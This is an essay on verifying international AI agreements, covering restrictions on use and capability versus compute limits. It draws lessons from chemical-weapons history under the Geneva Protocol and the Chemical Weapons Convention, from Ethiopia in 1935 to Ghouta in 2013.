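# Verifying restrictions on AI uses and capabilities instead of on compute

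## Restricting what AI is used for, and what a verifier would have to show

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments have verified agreements on battleships, missiles and poison gas with spies, satellites, seismographs and visiting inspectors, and since about 2023 a small group of researchers has studied how governments might do the same for artificial intelligence. Most of that research concerns the large data centers where companies build the most powerful AI systems. An agreement could instead forbid certain uses of AI or certain AI capabilities. Such rules are closer to what governments fear, but they are harder to check because a system that breaks them may run on a few machines in an ordinary office.

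A *model* is the core of a modern AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and the code that runs them. *Training* sets the weights by processing enormous quantities of data, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for a leading model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. *Inference* is running the finished model to get outputs. *Compute* is the computing power used for training, fine-tuning and inference.

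### Three kinds of rule

A *compute restriction* limits the amount of computation, or the number of chips, that anyone may use to train or run AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a hypothetical example in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a joint body monitor it. The verifier must find buildings, count chips and establish what the chips are computing.

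A *capability restriction* forbids having an AI system that can do a certain thing, whether or not it ever does it. One example would be a ban on holding any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The verifier has to establish a property of software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. A test result also covers only the version the inspectors tested, and the owner can retrain the model afterwards.

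A *use restriction* forbids an application of AI, such as autonomous cyberattack on power grids, whatever system carries it out. The verifier has to show that the act took place, and very often what its purpose was, since software that finds a hole in a network for an attacker will find the same hole for the network's owner. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues set aside agreements that are solely about intent because, they argue, nobody can verify them even in theory. A checkable use restriction therefore needs some outward sign of the forbidden purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention poses the same difficulty, because it defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list.

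Compute restrictions are meant to limit AI capabilities and uses, since hardly anyone objects to computation itself. The biggest training runs have produced the most capable models, so limiting those runs should limit capabilities, which should in turn limit uses. The restrictions work only to the extent that both of these steps hold.

### Why the research went to the chips

There is a good case for restricting compute as a stand-in for uses such as cyberattacks, which have almost none of the properties that make compute easier to control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons to focus on compute. Frontier AI requires it. Large clusters of chips take up enough space and power for outsiders to notice them. Suppliers can withhold chips because, unlike data or algorithms, chips can't simply be copied. Chips can be counted. And a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most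 advanced ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking rules on AI: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper limits all six to large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, because checking smaller activity would mean intruding on modest clusters and even home computers. Small violations are also hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods that rely on random sampling and approximation.

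They concede that a frontier model might do harm without running at scale, and that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military applications. Of their six methods, they think only the chip features and the network taps might still work on small deployments. Too few people take part in a small deployment for whistleblowers or interviews to be reliable, and its power use falls within the sensors' margin of error. Even the chip features and network taps require someone to find the chips first, then fit or inspect the equipment.

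Harack and colleagues rated several families of agreement twice, once for a start today and once after five years of serious effort. Rules on computation in data centres go from "No" to "Yes", while rules on AI-enabled weapons go only from "Very limited" to "Limited". These are expert judgements, and the "Yes" depends on states first taking major steps, such as installing new monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides guard. Still, the same people rated both kinds of rules and allowed the same five years for each. Rules on weapons rate lower because the weapons move around and armed forces keep them secret. Harack and colleagues mention cyber weapons only in a footnote, where they call robust agreements about creating them infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

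### Below the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each part of a compute regime would detect violations as the amount of compute needed for one falls. It argues that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would hold up fairly well, but that finding hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. Public research has matched 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular facility, though it looked only for large facilities, and somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of the chips have no known owner. The analysis excludes gaming cards and ordinary processors.

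They matter because of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and alter. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In August 2025, it estimated a lag of six to twelve months for models small enough to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500. It warned that this lag might be somewhat longer, since small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Both figures describe general ability, and a specific dangerous skill may spread faster or slower. But if large training runs continue under supervision and somebody publishes the results, supervision alone delays the spread of those capabilities by months.

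Fine-tuning widens the gap. Creating one of the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars when Harack and colleagues wrote, but making small changes to an open one and running it a little costs thousands, on consumer hardware. Those changes can include training away its safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the developer cannot undo a release, because nobody can recall or patch the copies. A lower threshold could bring small systems under the regime, but the same review cites work finding that a threshold low enough to stop attacks by miniaturised AI systems would disrupt a great deal of innocent academic and business use.

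In *small-scale deployment*, an AI system runs on so little hardware that no agreed register or outside observation would identify it. Compute restrictions do not cover such systems. Capability and use restrictions formally do, but whether anyone could check compliance is a separate question.

### Inspection, intelligence and incident evidence

A verifier who cannot count chips needs another way to learn about the software or the act. *Inspection* means visiting a site, reading records, taking samples or testing a model with the consent of the state concerned. *Intelligence* is information a government collects without consent, through agents, intercepted messages or satellites. *Incident evidence* is what a violation leaves behind, such as chemical samples, victims' records or server logs. It comes too late to prevent that violation, but the victim often holds it, so the violator cannot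 refuse access to it.

*Detection* means finding that somebody broke a rule, and *attribution* means establishing who did it. When an army crosses a border, the victim learns both at once. Harack and colleagues contrast this with cyberattacks, where the victim generally does not know precisely who is attacking. They think this difference helps explain why wars between states are rare and cyberattacks are common, because a threat to punish is less credible when the attacker may stay anonymous. This may be too bleak, since governments do publicly name attackers. But under a ban on autonomous attacks, the victim must also show that AI ran the operation with little human direction. The best evidence for that is on the attacker's own machines, or in the inference records of whichever company served the model, if anyone has the right to sample them.

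An accused state also has difficulty proving that it is complying. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. Even a full and honest account of what one team does leaves open whether another team exists. Verifiers can partly overcome this problem when the forbidden activity depends on an input of known and finite quantity. If inspectors account for 95% of a country's chips, at most 5% can be used to break the rules, provided that the total is right. There is no such total for acts such as cyberattacks.

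Some doubt will always remain, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, partly because of this disagreement, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

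### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, states how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. In its odds form it reads:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the odds that the accused state is cheating. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the state is cheating divided by its probability if the state is not. For example, if the odds start at 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) and an intercepted message is six times as probable from a cheating state as from an honest one, the odds become 6 to 9 (a 40% chance).

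The rule is at least as useful when the inspectors find nothing. Suppose the odds that a state is cheating start at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and the inspectors would catch a cheat nine times in ten and never accuse an innocent state. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which lowers the odds to 1 to 40, a little over 2%. If the inspectors would catch a cheat only one time in ten, the ratio is 0.9, and an identically worded report lowers the chance of cheating only to about 18%. The more likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one, the more a clean report should reduce suspicion. For a model on a handful of machines, the chance of finding a violation may be very low, and sending a second team to look in the same places hardly raises it.

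Attributing an attack requires a separate calculation from establishing that it happened. Logs from a wrecked control system may leave no doubt that an attack took place but still be about equally probable whichever of two states carried it out. The likelihood ratio between the two suspects is then close to 1, so even detailed logs can't show which state was responsible.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

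More intrusive inspection would raise the chance of catching a cheat, but states often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating not worthwhile, and this minimum is higher when a cheat could succeed faster or gain a larger advantage. But inspectors also see things that would help their own government in a war, such as weak points in a base's defences. Beyond some maximum degree of openness, the monitoring state does better to exploit what it has learned than to keep to the deal. Where intelligence alone is not enough, an agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, some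 deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The minimum access inspectors need is high when the banned activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to civilian work. Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical bans. Inspectors could verify a ban on making uranium or plutonium for bombs by visiting a few large, slow plants. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to roam military bases, because the work is small enough to go on at many of them and could pass for testing of conventional explosives. They add that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact. The maximum access a state can accept is low when the banned activity sits among other secrets, and a state's cyber operators often work inside its intelligence services. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating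 than it looks, because an honest state with other secrets to protect may also refuse.

To find which technologies make the trade-off worst, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, scored 24 weapon technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to a few tasks, so inspectors learn little about anything else, and states have let them in. Naval vessels are widely used, but military ones are easy to recognise, so states could check compliance through intelligence. Technologies that are both hard to tell apart and widely used, including cyber weapons and drones, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where almost every attempt at agreement failed. The dead zone holds only five cases, and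 negotiations also fail for reasons other than technology, so the pattern may not always hold. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, because any sign of a military purpose would lie deep inside the software, and states would be reluctant to show software that their companies and armed forces both depend on.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful, because inspection no longer has to involve a person looking at secrets. One party can run agreed code on its private data while the other sees only the result, with proof that the right code ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the maximum, which is what an agreement needs. Harack does not trust current versions to withstand a great power determined to break them. The technique also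 works only on hardware that the owner has declared, so it does not solve the problem of undeclared servers.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities. States would watch for the effects of what others do and stop trying to control what they develop or possess. This amounts to a case for use restrictions, and it spares governments most of the inspections they would refuse. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

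## The 1925 Geneva Protocol: a ban on use, checked after the violation

Governments took this approach to poison gas a century ago. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 forbids using poisonous gases, similar liquids and materials, and bacteriological methods in war. It is one page long, and 147 states had joined it by June 2025, according to the disarmament website The Trench.

The Protocol left everything short of use legal, so a party could develop, manufacture and stockpile gas. The American nonprofit NTI notes that it also has no verification mechanism and implicitly leaves out civil wars. Many parties narrowed it further with reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. France's 1926 reservation, a model for others, bound France only towards other parties and released it from the ban towards any enemy that broke the rule or had an ally that did. With enough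 such reservations, the ban became a promise among the parties not to use gas first. The reservations also gave every government a reason to keep a stockpile, since the only likely penalty for a violation was retaliation in kind, which required having gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) explains that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations because they contradict the later treaties that ban the weapons outright.

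The Protocol had no inspectors, so it depended on violations becoming known without them. For gas this seemed a safe assumption, because an attack large enough to matter would leave thousands of witnesses burnt and choking.

### Ethiopia, 1935–36

Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 20 September 1935, and Italy, already a party, invaded two weeks later. Ethiopia later gave the League of Nations a list of chemical attacks, the first dated 22 December. By 30 December the emperor, Haile Selassie, had protested to the League by telegram. According to Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, foreign doctors with the ambulance units recorded the smell and appearance of the substance and the wounds it caused, which pointed to sulphur mustard, an oily liquid that blisters skin and lungs. Italian forces made some captured medical staff sign statements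 that the accusations were false. Italian aircraft also bombed the field hospitals where these witnesses worked. The ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs* quotes a Red Cross delegate who thought that hardly one of the hospitals had escaped attack or attempted attack.

Italy's use of gas was public knowledge in Europe during the war, but the amount it used was much less certain. A 1941 US intelligence bulletin gave a figure of 4,336 mustard bombs, and a Soviet estimate attributed 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, but Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate figures.

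Italy's defence was mainly legal. It accused Ethiopian troops of using dumdum bullets and committing atrocities, and argued that the Protocol allowed gas in retaliation for war crimes. This argument was weak even by the standards of the day, because the common reservations to the Protocol allowed gas only in reply to gas, and Italy does not appear to have made any reservations. But the League decided by consensus, and Britain and France hoped to have Italy on their side against Germany. The League had imposed limited economic sanctions, which did not cover oil, over the invasion itself, and it lifted them in July 1936 after Italy had won. In 1996, Italy officially admitted that it had used gas.

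### The missions to Iran and Iraq, 1984–88

Iran joined the Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931. The two had been at war since 1980, and on 3 November 1983 Iran told the UN that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Iraq wanted the UN to deal with the war as a whole and opposed a separate inquiry. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists on his own authority. They reached Tehran on 13 March 1984, more than four months after the complaint.

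The next day the specialists were very lucky to find an unexploded bomb, leaking from its fuse, in a stretch of desert that Iraqi aircraft had reportedly bombed the previous morning. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984), Iranian volunteers removed the fuse, the specialists packed samples of a dark, oily liquid, and couriers took one sample to a Swedish defence laboratory and another to a Swiss one. The Swedish laboratory found more than 98% mustard and the Swiss just under 90%. The team's doctor examined 41 living casualties and found that 32 had a pattern of injury that only an agent like mustard produces.

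The origin of their other find was less certain. On 18 March Iranian officials showed the team some liquid from a bomb that had reportedly fallen the day before. An Iranian soldier had collected it, and when the specialists asked to see pieces of the bomb, the officials said there was no time. Both laboratories identified the liquid as tabun, a nerve agent. The doctor also examined six men from the same attack who had tremors and streaming eyes, and most had pinpoint pupils, as nerve-agent victims do. These patients would have been harder to arrange than the liquid, which Iran could in principle have obtained anywhere.

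The specialists concluded that mustard and tabun had been dropped in aerial bombs, but they did not say who had dropped them. They had been instructed to determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, of what type and to what extent. The Security Council condemned the use on 30 March, also without naming a user, and Iraq suggested that Iran had fabricated the evidence. A year later the team's doctor examined Iranian soldiers in European hospitals and again confirmed the use of mustard. According to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, the claim that the gas came from aircraft rested on what most of the patients told him.

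The UN then put the same specialists on call, which shortened the next delay. Iran asked for a mission on 12 February 1986, and three of the four specialists arrived on 26 February. Part of the delay came from waiting for the Council to finish debating a resolution. The United Nations' *Rapport de la mission envoyée par le Secrétaire général* (1986) says that the delay and heavy rain, which had flooded much of the area, limited the team's chemical work. A portable detector still registered mustard vapour in craters two weeks old, and soil from a field hospital bombed the day before the visit contained 0.1 to 0.2% mustard. But the team's only evidence of nerve agents was the testimony of Iranian doctors, one of whom described about 1,000 patients with symptoms of nerve-gas poisoning.

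This time it named Iraq. A captured Iraqi pilot said he had flown two "special missions" with chemical bombs, and he described bombs whose colour, shape, markings and weight matched those the team had examined in 1984. Nine wounded Iraqi soldiers said their own air force had gassed them. They said they knew the planes were Iraqi because they were bombing Iranian positions and drawing Iranian fire.

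The case against Iraq hardly depended on the pilot's testimony and rested mostly on the circumstances of the war. Only two states were fighting, and bombs were falling from the air on the Iranian side. For Iran to be responsible, it would have had to bomb its own troops and a field hospital, then keep the secret among hundreds of casualties. The team believed that the pilot spoke freely, but Iran could have coached him, since he was a prisoner in an Iranian hospital and Iran had handled the same type of bomb in 1984.

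On 21 March 1986, more than 28 months after Iran's first complaint, the Council strongly condemned Iraq's use of gas in a statement by its president. The statement named Iraq this time but came with no penalty.

In 1987 the specialists visited both countries. They confirmed further Iraqi attacks, which had now injured civilians. They also found Iraqi soldiers injured by mustard gas and possibly phosgene, which attacks the lungs, but could not determine who was responsible. CBW Events' *May 2017 selections* (2017), a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes their covering letter, in which they wrote that "technically there is little more that we can do" to help stop the attacks. The chronology also mentions rumours that the team met Iraqi Kurds whom Iraq had gassed, but left them out of its report because they fell outside its remit.

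### Halabja and the Council's resolutions

In March 1988 gas killed thousands of people in Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iranian troops had just taken. Iran asked for a full investigation, but the UN Secretary-General sent only one doctor, who went to Iran. He established that patients had chemical injuries and that many were civilians, but without a munitions expert he could not say who had dropped the bombs. In its *Letter dated 30 July 2002*, the Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations (2002) attributes the limited investigation to political expediency in the Security Council, where some members were preparing an arms embargo against Iran. As a party to the war, Iran had an interest in saying so, but several powerful Council members did not want Iraq to lose.

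The gap allowed a rival account, in which Iran had gassed the town. That account relied largely on signs that some victims had died of cyanide, a weapon Iraq was not known to possess. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* finds no clear proof that Iraq ever made cyanide weapons, but notes that it had cyanide for manufacturing tabun. The 1986 mission had already reported that an exploding tabun bomb can release hydrogen cyanide. Signs of cyanide were therefore consistent with an Iraqi attack and did little to implicate Iran. An investigator at the site could have looked for bomb fragments.

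In May 1988, the UN Security Council condemned the use of gas in resolution 612 and told both sides to refrain from it. Two further missions went out in July. The one to Iran found gas attacks becoming more frequent and more intense. The one to Iraq examined rusty, leaking grenades that Iraq said it had captured from Iranian forces, but the laboratory could not confirm a chemical agent in the liquid. The Council adopted resolution 620 on 26 August, after the ceasefire, and did not name a culprit in it. It called for tighter control of chemical exports and promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again.

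### A standing procedure, without a standing body

The Secretary-General's Mechanism grew out of these improvised missions. The UN General Assembly created it in November 1987 to investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989) sets out its procedure, which six experts wrote. The procedure begins when any UN member submits a report with supporting information. The Secretary-General assesses this with expert advisers and may ask for clarification within 24 to 36 hours. He should decide whether to investigate, if possible within 24 hours of receiving the report, and send any team within 48 hours of deciding. The team may interview anyone it considers necessary. It also takes samples and sends them to laboratories that governments nominated in advance. The host can have duplicates of the samples. A report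 on the investigation then goes to all UN members.

An investigation can fail if the team cannot enter the country. The experts agreed that a state should admit the team if asked, but they could not require it and called their whole procedure "recommendations only". If a state refuses, the Secretary-General can send the team to look for evidence in a neighbouring country. Failing that, he can assess whatever the accuser supplied, but he must say that nobody could verify it.

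The Mechanism has no permanent inspectors. *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a roster of experts and laboratories available at short notice. Since 1997 the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention has handled chemical cases among that treaty's members. But the Mechanism is still the only international means of investigating an alleged attack with biological weapons, as the German peace research institute PRIF (2026) emphasises. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists the Mechanism's use for Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and for Syria in 2013.

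### Ghouta, 2013

Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government asked the UN in March 2013 to investigate an attack near Aleppo. The Secretary-General set up a mission within days. Negotiations over which sites it could visit took five months, and the team did not reach Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs a few miles from the team's hotel. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the US government's count.

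The inspectors entered on 26 August, after the government and the rebels had agreed to local ceasefires. They measured craters, collected rocket parts and soil, and took blood from survivors, more than four in five of whom tested positive for sarin. In their report, published on 16 September, they found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin in surface-to-surface rockets. They did not say who fired the rockets, because their mandate covered only whether anyone had used chemical weapons.

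Still, the report gave the compass bearings along which two of the rockets had arrived, and outside analysts extended the lines until they crossed at a Syrian army base about nine kilometres away. Engineers later estimated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres. This undermined the inference that the rockets came from the base, but it did not clear the government, which had the rockets, the sarin programme and forces closer to the suburbs. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

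The political response did not wait for the inspectors. The United States had accused the government on the basis of its own intelligence and threatened air strikes. On 14 September, two days before the UN published anything, Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention. The inspectors' findings made it much harder to deny that there had been an attack at all, but the pressure came from a government that had already made up its mind. (Other bodies later received a mandate to name users in Syria.)

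### Yellow rain

A government that has reached a firm conclusion can also be wrong. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies were using *mycotoxins*, poisons produced by moulds, in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, followed by sickness and death. The physical evidence at that point was one leaf and stem sample from Cambodia, in which an American university laboratory had found the toxins.

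Later findings undermined the case. British and US Army laboratories found no toxins in dozens of further samples. The yellow spots were mostly pollen, and the grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which swarms release from high up during mass flights, and in 1984 they were caught in such a shower in Thailand. When a US government team interviewed refugees again, many accounts changed or proved to be second-hand. UN experts had tried to investigate in 1981 and 1982, but the states concerned refused them entry, so they had to work from refugee camps across the border. They reported that they could neither regard the allegations as proven nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

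The US government never withdrew the charge, and a few scholars still defend part of it. Some of the refugees were certainly attacked from the air, and some may have been exposed to a different chemical. But the yellow spots were very weak evidence of toxin warfare, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because bees would have left them on the leaves whether or not anyone was spraying poison. A steel bomb filled with nearly pure mustard has no such innocent explanation. The Swiss laboratory that tested the 1984 mustard sample also looked for mycotoxins and found none.

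### Does exposure deter?

The argument for banning use alone is that violations reveal themselves, so a state that expects exposure will hold back. It can be written as a product:

expected cost of a violation = P(detection) × P(attribution, given detection) × P(punishment, given attribution) × severity of the punishment

Suppose, for illustration, that the first three terms are 95%, 90% and 5%. The violator then faces about a 4% chance of punishment. Perfect detection would raise this only to 4.5%, while raising the third term to 50% would raise it to about 43%.

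By Iran's count, eight UN missions went to the region. Their findings became steadily firmer, but Iraq's chemical attacks became more frequent. After 1986, Iraq had little to fear from being found out again. Italy was in a similar position, since it was winning the war in Ethiopia despite losing the argument in Geneva. These cases are fairly strong evidence that exposure alone does not deter a government that expects to go unpunished.

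Fear of retaliation seems to explain the Protocol's most successful period better than respect for the ban does. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind. Neither could Ethiopia, where Italy had used gas. The ban may still have helped by singling out gas as a weapon whose use would bring retaliation. In February 1986, Iran hinted that it might use gas itself unless the UN found a way to stop Iraq.

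### Conditions, and how far AI meets them

Checking after the fact worked best when the weapon left a lasting physical trace, investigators could reach the victims, and few parties could have been responsible. The findings could change behaviour only if some government was willing to punish the violator.

| Case | Lasting trace | Access to victims | Few possible culprits | Will to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
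| Ethiopia | Mustard burns | Yes, through foreign doctors | Yes, Italy controlled the air | Very little |
| Iran–Iraq | Mustard yes, nerve agents briefly | Good in Iran, poor for Halabja | Yes, two armies | Very little |
| Yellow rain | None that held up | Refugees only, usually much later | Yes, if attacks occurred | Strong, and ahead of the evidence |
| Ghouta | Sarin in blood and soil | After five days | Yes, two sides | Strong, for a few weeks |
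| Ban on autonomous cyberattack (hypothetical) | Logs, which an intruder can delete or forge | Usually, if the victim cooperates | No | Depends on the attacker |

Investigators would get access most easily under a use restriction on autonomous cyberattack, because the victim can invite them in, as Iran did. A company may prefer to keep quiet about a break-in, but a government whose power grid has failed probably won't.

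Finding evidence of a violation is a bigger problem, partly because logs are easier to destroy than traces of mustard agent. The Protocol also bans a substance, which ends up in the soil and in victims' lungs, while a ban on autonomous attacks forbids a method. The damage can look the same whether a person typed the commands or a model chose them. An AI-designed nerve agent raises the same difficulty, because a blood sample identifies the agent but not who or what designed it.

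An AI-enabled attack would also have more than two suspects. At Abadan in 1986, knowing whose aircraft were overhead was enough to identify the attacker. Attackers on a network can come from anywhere, and open-weight models make the tools available to groups that no treaty binds. With many plausible suspects, it takes stronger evidence to identify the attacker, and the yellow rain affair shows how readily a government can blame an adversary it already suspects when the evidence falls short.

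Some forbidden uses would have no victim in a position to complain. If an agreement banned AI surveillance of a state's own population, for example, the people being watched might never notice a violation, and those who did would have to report it from inside the accused state, much as the Iraqi Kurds had to in 1987.

In practice, the Protocol relied on retaliation in kind as its penalty. That penalty would still be available, because a use restriction lets every party keep the capability. But a government has to know whom to retaliate against, as each side in the Second World War would have known if it had been gassed.

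## The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test, and AI that designs weapons

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but let governments keep them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, governments may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use them. Members also had to destroy any they owned while inspectors watched. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

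The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the possession of chemical weapons, which are hard to define. Factories, hospitals and farms use thousands of chemicals that can kill. Banning them all would have closed much of the chemical industry, but a ban on only the agents known when the talks ended in 1992 would have encouraged weapons chemists to invent new ones. The negotiators therefore defined a chemical weapon by what its owner intends to do with it, a rule known as the *general-purpose criterion*.

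### The definition, clause by clause

Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW, begins its definition of chemical weapons with *toxic chemicals* and their *precursors*. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. A precursor is a chemical that reacts to form a toxic one. So far, the definition covers pesticides, anaesthetics and swimming-pool chlorine, as well as molecules that nobody has made yet.

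The next clause excludes most of them. A toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Armed forces may use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as in rocket fuel, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control. Because the definition covers every toxic chemical by default, a government cannot evade it by choosing one the negotiators did not know about.

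The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This clause lets inspectors use the types and amounts of chemicals in a warehouse as evidence of intentions they cannot observe. Suppose that one in a thousand honest defence laboratories would hold ten tonnes of nerve agent, compared with half of weapons programmes. The likelihood ratio is then 500, so finding ten tonnes raises a 5% suspicion of a weapons programme to about 96%. The Convention itself sets one quantity limit, under which a member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

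Munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, even when empty, and so is equipment specifically designed for using them.

### Lists for the inspectors

Inspectors could not examine the purpose of every toxic chemical, so the Convention also has three lists, called *schedules*. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and close relatives with little or no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Each year, members declare what their plants do with listed chemicals above certain quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. Members also declare sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors may visit those too.

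The lists limit the inspections without limiting the ban. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that routine verification follows the schedules, whereas the duty not to acquire or use chemical weapons covers any chemical at all. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, adds that inspectors cannot account for chemicals as strictly as they do for nuclear material. They rely mostly on spot checks and judgements of risk. (The destruction of declared weapons was an exception, because inspectors could count those.)

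National governments are mainly responsible for controlling chemicals that are not on the lists. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires each member to ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, to make violations a crime, and to set up a *National Authority* to deal with the OPCW. India's implementing act, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, copies the treaty's definition almost word for word, so an Indian court can convict someone over a chemical that appears on no list.

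This arrangement has been slow to work. At the end of 1999, according to Trapp, almost a third of the members' first declarations were still missing. In 2013, 97 members, about half the total, still had not adopted every measure they needed. A National Authority is also part of the government that appoints it, so it can catch a company or a cult but cannot be expected to expose its own country's army.

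### Chlorine and the Moscow theatre

The ban can reach chemicals that are not on the lists, such as chlorine. The Trench dates chlorine's first massive use as a weapon to 22 April 1915, but it is on no schedule, because the world uses tens of millions of tonnes a year to make plastics and clean drinking water. The rule on unlisted organic chemicals does not cover chlorine either, because it is an element, so a chlorine plant can run for decades without a visit from the OPCW.

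After Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, government helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on opposition-held towns, OPCW investigators later concluded. Syria denied it. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists, but it counts as a chemical weapon when someone intends to poison people with it. This purpose test was no help in detecting the plan beforehand, because a chlorine cylinder looks the same whether it is going to a waterworks or an airfield. The evidence came from the places where the cylinders landed.

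Governments disagreed about the purpose itself in the case of incapacitating agents. In October 2002, Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in the Dubrovka Theatre in Moscow. Russian special forces ended the siege by filling the hall with an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. They were not on any of the Convention's schedules, and the Convention allows law enforcement, which includes ending a siege. They did not meet the treaty's definition of riot control agents, whose effects must disappear soon after exposure, but the Convention does not clearly limit police to such agents. The remaining question was whether the type and quantity of the chemicals were consistent with law enforcement.

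The members took 19 years to answer it. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) rests on a finding by the organisation's scientific advisers that the margin between a disabling dose and a dangerous one can be very small. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to it, and police need it to work quickly. A concentration that stops a gunman in one corner of a hall may kill a hostage in another. The members therefore decided that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Fifty-two countries sponsored the decision (OPCW, 2021), which passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it.

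Russia's envoy complained to TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the decision does not name the chemicals it bans, and that farming, medicine and other fields use about 10,000 such substances. This objection is weak, because the decision restricts a method of delivery and does not affect a hospital's stock of anaesthetics. A US government compliance report, hosted by Iran Watch, links the decision partly to concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. The bigger problem is that a laboratory with such plans, though it can no longer claim to be preparing for hostage rescues, can still claim to be studying anaesthesia or protection, which the decision does not restrict.

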